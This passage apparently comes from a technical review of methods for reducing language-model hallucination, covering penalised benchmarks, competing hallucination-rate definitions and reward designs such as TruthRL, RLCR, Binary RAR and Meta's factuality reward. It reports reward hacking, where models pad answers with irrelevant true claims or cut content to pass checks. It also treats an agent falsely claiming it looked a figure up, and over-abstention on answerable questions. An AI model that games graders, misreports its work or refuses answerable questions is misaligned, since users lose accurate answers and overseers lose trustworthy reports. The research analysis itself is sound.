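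One possible reason is that post-training damages the model's ability to estimate its own confidence, which the rule relies on. The 2025 paper reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and notes that models can lose this match during reinforcement learning. Prompting a model to answer only above 75% confidence doesn't give it a good estimate of that confidence. That probably takes training with a suitable reward, as in TruthRL, a later method that rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly.

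### A public benchmark with a penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The benchmark belongs to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. A language-model agent wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The final score ranges from −100 to 100.

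AA-Omniscience's scoring rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with the confidence target fixed at 50%. They consider a score with a fixed target arguably better than plain accuracy, but not right for every use. They also expect separate hallucination tests, of which AA-Omniscience is one, to have little effect while the main benchmarks stay as they are.

According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the benchmark in late 2025. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 36. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mostly because it got more questions right. Anthropic's models had led at the benchmark's launch, which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to their low hallucination rate.

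In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 13 to 54. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, because scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

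The penalty also changes the order of the top models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, so it outscores Fable once the penalty for each error exceeds about half a point. A lawyer might reasonably prefer Fable if they check every answer, but should otherwise prefer Carbon.

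### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand because three different figures go by that name. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30, its errors are 30% of all questions, 43% of the 70 it attempted, and 50% of the 60 it didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's page on SimpleQA uses the share of all questions. Artificial Analysis uses the share of questions not answered correctly, which include partial answers and abstentions.

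The table applies all three to models from this section. The counts for the two models on AA-Omniscience v1.1 are estimates from the published scores, and rounding affects the totals.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
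| Claude Fable 5.1 (AA-Omniscience) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (AA-Omniscience) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The table shows how much the choice of denominator can change a result, though it can't be used to rank models across the two tests, because their questions differ. Fable's errors are 24% of its attempts and gpt-5-thinking-mini's are 54%, but by Artificial Analysis's definition the rates are 69% for Fable and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. That definition excludes correct answers from the denominator. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, which is useful for studying bluffing. Most users want to know the chance that an answer they see is false, which this definition doesn't measure.

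Published accounts sometimes confuse these definitions. An article on DeepLearning.AI's site, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. Under the benchmark's definition, the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, which fits its score of 13.

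Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, so a figure of about 4% for Carbon is wrong on this measure, although Carbon did answer between 4% and 5% of all questions incorrectly. Argon's total score isn't among the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about half the questions correctly.

A model can get a low rate without knowing much. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, went to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on about as much computing power as a phone has. OpenAI's page on the research gives a charitable explanation for results like this. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how sure it is. But a model that declined nearly every question, whether or not it knew the answer, would also get 1%. Only the number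 of right answers would distinguish it from a model that declined just the questions it couldn't answer.

### Where the rule stops working

The calculation assumes one question with one right answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it fits open-ended writing badly, since they would count a biography as an error if it contained a single false claim. A biography with one wrong date would then lose as many points as an entirely invented one. Scoring each claim separately gives finer scores, but raises the same problem as FActScore, which is how much weight to give each claim.

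Some benchmarks for agents now penalize fabrication strictly. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalizes an agent that would otherwise have passed. It does less to deter an agent that is stuck, which presumably gets no credit for admitting it and so has little to lose by inventing the missing part. Honesty is the better choice for that agent only if a fabrication scores lower than an admission.

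Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. A single penalty can't reflect these differences. Kalai and colleagues also leave out most of the ways people express doubt, such as hedging, giving a vaguer answer or asking what the question means. An agent that told the board "probably about £18 million, but I couldn't confirm it" might be more useful than one that declined, but a grader with three categories would have to put that answer in one of them.

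A stated confidence target is also unrealistic outside a test. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Scoring with hidden penalties would expose this, so evaluators probably need both stated and hidden penalties. Kalai and colleagues also see a use for hidden penalties that suit the context, to test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

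For agents, the rule's largest gap is that it grades only the final answer. The penalty discourages guessing when a search doesn't find the figure. But suppose the agent remembers the right sales total, never opens the database, and tells the manager that it looked the figure up. It still earns the full point, because the rule doesn't grade the false statement about its work. HalluHard, a later benchmark, closes part of this gap by judging whether the sources a model cites support its answer.

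## TruthRL: rewarding abstention above error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, using as the reward a simple form of the test-scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses one point. They wanted fewer false answers without over-abstention, which means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly.

### How two rewards treat "I don't know"

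Wei and colleagues compared a ternary reward with the binary kind that developers commonly use:

$$r_{\text{ternary}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right} \\ 0 & \text{abstains} \\ -1 & \text{wrong} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the toolmaker's agent answers the sales question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with an invented figure. Under the binary reward, both answers get −1. That is also the group's mean, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Under the ternary reward, the abstention gets 0 and the invented figure gets −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively.

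In a group of n answers, of which R are right and W are wrong, the mean ternary reward is (R − W)/n. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 - (R-W)/n}{s} = \frac{W-R}{n\,s}$$

where s is the group's standard deviation. This is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight answers, each with two abstentions.

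| Group and reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, ternary | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Over many samples, the share of right attempts approaches the model's chance of answering correctly. The ternary reward therefore sets a confidence threshold of one half, as the general penalty formula does with a penalty of 1. Right answers still gain the most in both ternary groups, so training still reinforces them on questions that the model sometimes gets right. By the formula, a group with both an abstention and a right answer discourages abstaining only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe every such group as discouraging it.

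These experiments prompted the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, so the samples contained some abstentions for GRPO to reinforce. Before training, Llama abstained on about 8% of questions when it had documents to read. The binary reward quickly reduced that share to almost zero.

### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, on Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. The models received retrieved documents in one condition and answered from memory in the other. A larger Llama model judged each answer against a reference answer.

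The table gives averages over the four sets, per 100 questions. The model declined the remainder.

| Model and condition | Before: right | Before: wrong | Binary: right | Binary: wrong | Ternary: right | Ternary: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, documents | 37.7 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama, memory | 32.1 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 14.6 |
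| Qwen, memory | 22.7 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

For Llama with documents, training with the ternary reward instead of the binary one led to 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 7.8 fewer right ones. In every row, the trade is worthwhile for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least 0.3 times as bad as a right one is good. The binary version of Llama attempted about 37 more questions per 100 but got only about eight more right, so most of the extra attempts were probably on questions it was unlikely to get right. A model that needs at least a 50% chance of being right before it answers should decline such questions.

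Only Llama with documents gave more right answers after training than before. In the other three rows, right answers fell by between one and four per 100, a small loss compared with the more than 30 wrong answers removed.

The threshold didn't transfer perfectly to new questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones in both conditions, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Llama with documents got 15.0 right and 15.9 wrong per 100 questions. It was still far more cautious than the binary version, which got 73.7 wrong.

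Larger models make fewer errors before TruthRL training, so they have less to gain from it. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was given documents, training cut its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% and left its right answers at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also tried DPO on Llama with documents. The training pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer on questions the model never got right, and a right answer above a wrong one on the rest. The trained model still got 51.1% of questions wrong. Rebuilding the pairs from the newly trained model reduced errors for three rounds, to 31.7%, but a fourth round raised them to 42.8%. This fits the weakness of fixed pairs in the earlier biography work.

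### Why fixed labels misjudge what a model knows

An older way to teach abstention is to write it into the training answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then trained it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if not. In a variant, they replaced the answers to the failed questions with phrases such as "It is not known".

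Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning baseline is closer to the variant. They sampled 256 answers to each question, changed its label to "I don't know" if none was right, and ran SFT on the relabelled data.

When answering from memory, Qwen trained this way got 11.3 questions wrong per 100, slightly fewer than the 12.9 with TruthRL. But it got only 9.8 right, compared with 18.6 with TruthRL and 22.7 before any training. This drop in right answers was about three times as large as the drop with TruthRL.

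With documents, the same recipe produced too little abstention. Llama declined only about 11% of questions and got 48.8% wrong. The labelling rule probably explains part of this. A question the model gets right just once in 256 tries keeps its answer as the label, so SFT trains the model to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong. TruthRL would favour abstention on that question until the model's chance of answering correctly reached one half.

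The clearest case of over-abstention came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. Llama got 83.0% right before training and 84.6% after TruthRL. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right. Ordinary SFT, which used no "I don't know" labels, also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, so the labels weren't the only cause. Another baseline, which trained on the model's own reasoning as well as its answers, kept accuracy at 79.5%. The R-Tuning model may therefore have declined some problems because it could no longer solve them.

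In Zhang and colleagues' results, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the replacement variant answered only 9.6% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in subjects it had trained on. The model had scored 26.8% before training, and random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Since it knew few of the answers to begin with, the low answer rate is not good evidence of severe over-abstention.

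### An extra reward for admitting ignorance

Wei and colleagues then combined the two approaches. On questions the model had failed in all 256 samples, they gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. On all other questions, they kept the usual reward.

Adding this to the binary reward reduced Llama's wrong answers with documents from 47.7 to 38.3 per 100, but also reduced right answers by about two. Adding it to the ternary reward left wrong answers at about 19 per 100 and again reduced right answers by about two. Wei and colleagues attribute this failure to the labels, which record which questions the model could answer before training and aren't updated as it learns.

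The arithmetic of GRPO points to the same cause. In a group with only abstentions and errors, the ternary reward already gives 0 and −1. Changing these to +1 and −1 doubles the gap but also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The extra reward matters only when a group contains a right answer, and then it penalizes that answer. A model that had just learned to find the sales figure in the documents would lose a point for reporting it.

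### Moving the threshold

A threshold of one half is convenient, but different applications need different thresholds. If abstaining earns *a* points instead of 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
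|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but it scores the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same reward used to train the second model. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, the third model would win, with a score of 3.1 against −1.6 for the second. Per 100 questions, the third model gave 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones than the second. That is too cautious for a quiz but reasonable for questions about medical doses.

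Training fixes a single threshold for each of these models. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model from an earlier attempt had behaved much the same whatever the target.

He and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trace that failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and a share ρ of the answers has the higher reward, the advantages are

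$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In other groups, an error penalized by nine points has the same advantage as one penalized by a single point. Groups with all three outcomes were rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer. TruthRL uses the same division, but the shifts in the table above suggest that its groups still provided enough signal.

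Their method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. High targets then produce very large penalties that can destabilise training, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for those targets. For Qwen3 4B, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model's behaviour was again nearly the same at every target, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

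At the highest target, 81% is still below the requested 90%, and performance on factual recall was much worse than this average. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger of the two models fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that was right on only 9% of its answers at every target would fall about as far short, and this model got 8% right when it had to answer every question. The model declined more questions as the target rose, but apparently not the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

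### Stating a confidence instead of declining

An agent could also report the £18.3 million and add that it is 60% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. An agent that is 60% sure earns 0.84 if the figure is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. Claiming certainty would earn 1 or −1.

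If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence never helps. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which made it perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at 0%.

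The RLCR experiments trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, so that many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Calibration error was the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. A user asking about a subject unfamiliar to the model would therefore still see confidence figures that were off by about 21 points on average.

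Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence are closely related. He and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward is twice the average of abstention rewards over every threshold t from 0 to 1, if a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. A model that states a confidence of q would answer at every threshold below q, so a right answer earns

$$2\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns −q², exactly as in RLCR. TruthRL trains at one of these thresholds, and RLCR at all of them together. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives a more general result, that abstention rewards with a threshold can generate a whole family of confidence rewards that a model can't exploit by misreporting its confidence.

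Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. It matched RLCR's accuracy, but its calibration gap was 0.31. The comparison favours RLCR, because this model was not allowed to abstain during the test and had never been trained for calibration.

A perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still say false things, as Wei and colleagues point out, but software can hide any answer below a chosen confidence. He and colleagues applied such a filter to RLCR and compared the results with RLEC, counting both right and wrong answers. RLCR did slightly better with a 4-billion-parameter model and RLEC slightly better with a 30-billion one. The choice therefore depends more on where the answer goes than on these results. A finance director can decide what to do with an answer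 marked "60% sure", but when a figure goes straight into a spreadsheet, that decision has to be made beforehand.

*CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two ideas for models that answer from retrieved documents. It penalises a mismatch between confidence and correctness, and it bases the reward for abstaining on how well the model does when it attempts the same question. If most attempts are right, an "I don't know" was probably needless. The abstention reward therefore accounts for over-abstention on each question, whereas a fixed reward of 0 does so only through the other samples in the group.

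### What short questions leave untested

All of these rewards need a checker that recognises a right answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. This is probably because strict rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining earns more reward on average than answering. The problem is manageable for short questions with reference answers, but a request to summarise a company's year has no such reference.

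Checking only the final answer also rewards unsupported claims that happen to be true. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It found no document saying that she had won it, and concluded that the answer was zero. This was correct, so the judge gave it one point more than "I don't know" would have earned. But the model had treated the lack of evidence for a win as evidence that she hadn't won, and the same reasoning would have produced a false answer if the documents had left out a win.

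Wei and colleagues tried adding a reward for reasoning that a judge rated relevant and precise. One version raised the share of good reasoning from 56.6% to 59.1%, but lowered the overall score, right answers minus wrong ones, from 37.2 to 36.1. The judge didn't check whether the documents supported each step.

The tests with documents also differ from an agent's work because the experimenters ran the search, so the model couldn't search again with better terms. A search agent that declines to answer after one poor query may be giving up too soon. The results also don't show how the training affects writing, programming or following instructions. GSM8K was the only test outside factual questions. TruthRL passed it, but R-Tuning's performance on it collapsed, which shows that training on one kind of question can badly hurt performance on another.

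## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: checking whole answers against the web

Chen and colleagues trained on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, by checking the model's answers against web pages. Their reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), gives an answer 1 point if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the pages, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to reduce false claims without making the model worse at other tasks, a common side effect of earlier methods.

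### From a user's question to a single point

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 selected the ones that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues ran a Google search, stored up to ten pages before training began, and discarded the prompt if they found fewer than three reliable pages. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
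2. A keyword search through the stored pages picks out eight passages of up to 512 tokens.
3. A verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, compares each whole answer with the passages.
4. An answer with no contradiction earns 1, and any other answer earns 0.

Under its instructions, the verifier gives a 0 only for a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date or name, so a claim that the passages don't mention doesn't lower the score. In the earlier example of the email to the board, the annual report contradicted one of the ten claims and didn't address two others. FActScore gave the email 70%, but Binary RAR would give it 0. If the agent corrected the growth figure from 6% to 4%, the FActScore would rise to 80% and the Binary RAR score to 1, even though nothing in the report supports the claim that the finance director approved the figures.

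The verifier is this lenient because search results are incomplete, and a stricter one would punish true claims that are missing from the stored pages. If the search returns only irrelevant passages, every answer passes and the model learns nothing from that group of answers. The leniency also means that the reward does little to discourage fabrications too obscure for any web page to contradict.

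### Which answers pass

An answer passes only if all its claims do, so long answers are at a disadvantage. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of containing an error that the verifier catches, an answer with n claims passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 77% for five claims, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. The model can therefore raise its reward by getting more facts right, leaving out its least confident claims, or writing less.

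Admitting ignorance earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. If a group of eight answers has four that are right, two that are wrong and two that say "I don't know", the right answers and the abstentions each get an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong answers get −1.73. TruthRL's ternary reward would give the same abstentions −0.30, because the model can usually answer the question. Binary RAR itself does not discourage a model from declining every question.

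The KL penalty has to do that work. Chen and colleagues prove that their method makes answers with errors less likely while leaving the balance among error-free answers as it was. The reason can be seen in the policy that exactly maximises a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every passing answer has r = 1, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the original model wrote one passing answer twice as often as another, the trained model does too. A graded reward can change this ratio, because two error-free answers may receive different rewards.

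Under this result, however, training preserves only the mix of answers that pass. Suppose the original model writes a five-claim answer and a twenty-claim answer equally often, with the 5% error rate above. About 68% of its passing answers are short, so perfect training would raise the share of short answers from 50% to 68%. The result also describes an ideal end point on the training prompts, while a real run has to stop at some point and the model must then answer new questions.

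When the penalty's strength, β, was set to 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and its helpfulness score fell. Its answers stayed informative when β was 0.003.

### What happened to the errors

The model trained in the main experiments was Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers. The table's first two columns give the percentage of claims in long answers that are false or unsupported. The first column covers biographies, and the second covers WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The third column gives the percentage of short questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, which asks for single facts, and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Higher is better in the last two columns. AlpacaEval is a win rate against a fixed competitor, corrected for answer length.

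| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

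The paper gives two starting rates for long answers. The 76.2% in its introduction is for biographies alone, and the 61.9% in its results section is the average of biographies and WildHallucinations. The headline reduction of 39.3% refers to the average, which fell to 37.5%. The abstract of the first version also claims 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but those are drops in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

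VeriScore works like FActScore, but looks for evidence through a web search instead of in Wikipedia. Used as a reward, it scores an answer by the share of its claims that have support, rather than by whether the whole answer is free of errors. The model trained with it came fairly close to the Binary RAR model on long answers, and the two were practically level on WildHallucinations. They differed much more on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model's score fell by 22.8% and the Binary RAR model's by 1.4%.

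Much of the gain on short questions came from abstention. On PopQA, the Binary RAR model declined 55.2% of questions. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 and right answers from about 20 to 18. On GPQA, it declined 27.5%, and wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 and right answers from about 49 to 44. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts. When it could decline, only 40% of the PopQA answers it gave were right, below the 50% needed to break even if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one.

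The biographies became shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model mostly removed errors, about 16 per biography. This is the best evidence that it didn't simply learn to say less, although biographies are also where it had the most errors to remove.

### Gaming a claim-by-claim score

If an answer is scored by the percentage of its claims that are true, a model can raise the score by adding easy claims. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. Adding ten statements that nobody would dispute raises the score to 90%, even though both errors remain. Binary RAR gives both versions a reward of 0 if the verifier catches either error.

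Chen and colleagues found two versions of this in the VeriScore model. It added correct information that had little to do with the question, and it replaced specific details with general statements that were almost bound to be true. They then tried three intermediate rewards to see which feature of Binary RAR prevented the gaming:

- A VeriScore reward that paid 1 above a score of 0.5 and 0 below it still made the model less helpful, so a binary reward is not enough by itself.
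- A reward for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict again led to correct but less relevant answers.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier was open to exploitation too, because the verifier preferred certain styles of answer.

They conclude that the verifier has to judge the whole answer and return only pass or fail. This removes the model's incentive to pad its answers, but the model can still benefit from cutting content.

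*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a clinical model, describes a similar problem. It identifies two ways to game a penalty based on the share of hallucinated claims in long answers, and addresses them by making the penalty depend on how well the answer performs the medical task.

### Meta's three-part reward

Two months before Binary RAR, a team at Meta had found the same weaknesses but kept the graded score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes an early model that, when asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The paper also gives a hypothetical extreme, in which a model answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article.

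Its reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds support for. The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third adds a bonus of μ if a judge model prefers the answer to one that the model wrote before training. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the last. The judge assesses relevance and general quality, which the factual terms do not measure.

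The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, far too slow for a method that checks thousands. The Meta team reduced this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B a reasoning format with SFT, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is against the original Llama 3.1 8B.

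| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

At a low detail weight, an evaluator who looked only at the two factual columns would pick the model trained on precision and detail, which was the least helpful model. It had filled its answers with general facts that were true but irrelevant. The relevance bonus fixed this but lowered precision by about six points.

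The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its main results, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, therefore come from a two-part reward. The model still wrote more, probably in part because of the "+1" in the precision term. One supported claim scores 1/2 and nineteen score 19/20, so the precision term alone slightly rewards length.

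DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The improvement from online training was mostly in helpfulness.

These results make the comparison with Binary RAR less one-sided. The continuous baseline that Chen and colleagues trained appears to have had no relevance bonus, and it lost helpfulness much as Meta's model did without one. Their experiment shows that Binary RAR beats a VeriScore reward alone, but not that it beats Meta's full design. The two papers' figures can't show which is better, because the teams trained different models and tested them on mostly different questions. Meta tested factual questions and helpfulness but, unlike Chen and colleagues, not mathematics or programming. Meta's team also didn't have people check the answers, and it used versions of VeriScore for both training and grading.

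### Training on documents as well as memory

Binary RAR targets extrinsic hallucinations. A model that summarises a supplied report also needs to avoid intrinsic ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained on both at once. The team, from Peking University and the technology company Xiaomi, combined three kinds of prompt:

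- short trivia and mathematics questions, including some mathematics problems with no answer;
- questions about a supplied web document of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens;
- open questions without a document, for which only the checker sees the source pages.

For short questions, a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model's chance of being right is above 10%, a far lower threshold than TruthRL's 50%. For long answers, the reward is 1 if the sources support every claim and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Binary RAR because an unsupported claim fails the answer even if no source contradicts it. In place of a KL penalty, the reward drops by 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and by up to 0.2 for saying too little.

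The second deduction is too small to offset the advantage of making fewer claims. At a 5% error rate per claim, a two-claim answer passes 90% of the time and earns about 0.70 on average, even after the full 0.2 deduction. A twenty-claim answer avoids the deduction but earns only about 0.36 on average.

The results for Qwen3 4B show both effects. FACTS Grounding tests answers about supplied documents, and the other two sets test long answers from memory. The numbers of correct claims are calculated from the paper's claim counts and accuracy.

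| Test | Answers with no errors | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Training reduced both kinds of hallucination, but on supplied documents it also removed almost half of the correct content. That is harder to justify than saying nothing about an obscure actor, because the documents contained the facts. The biography result is also less impressive than it looks, because a refusal counts as an answer with no errors. Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of those requests, so refusals may make up most of the 44.2%.

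They tried two other ways to keep answers full. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made the model write more, but gave the lowest accuracy of the options. Asking a judge which answer was more informative added hardly any claims. They also compared the binary reward with a graded one, equal to the share of claims that had support. The graded reward did slightly better when claims were scored individually and about the same when whole answers were scored, so the binary reward had no special advantage in this set-up, which also deducted reward for thin answers.

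In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts instructed the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Tested without that instruction, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions. It had learned to follow the instruction, but not to detect when it lacked an answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

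### Did the model keep its skills?

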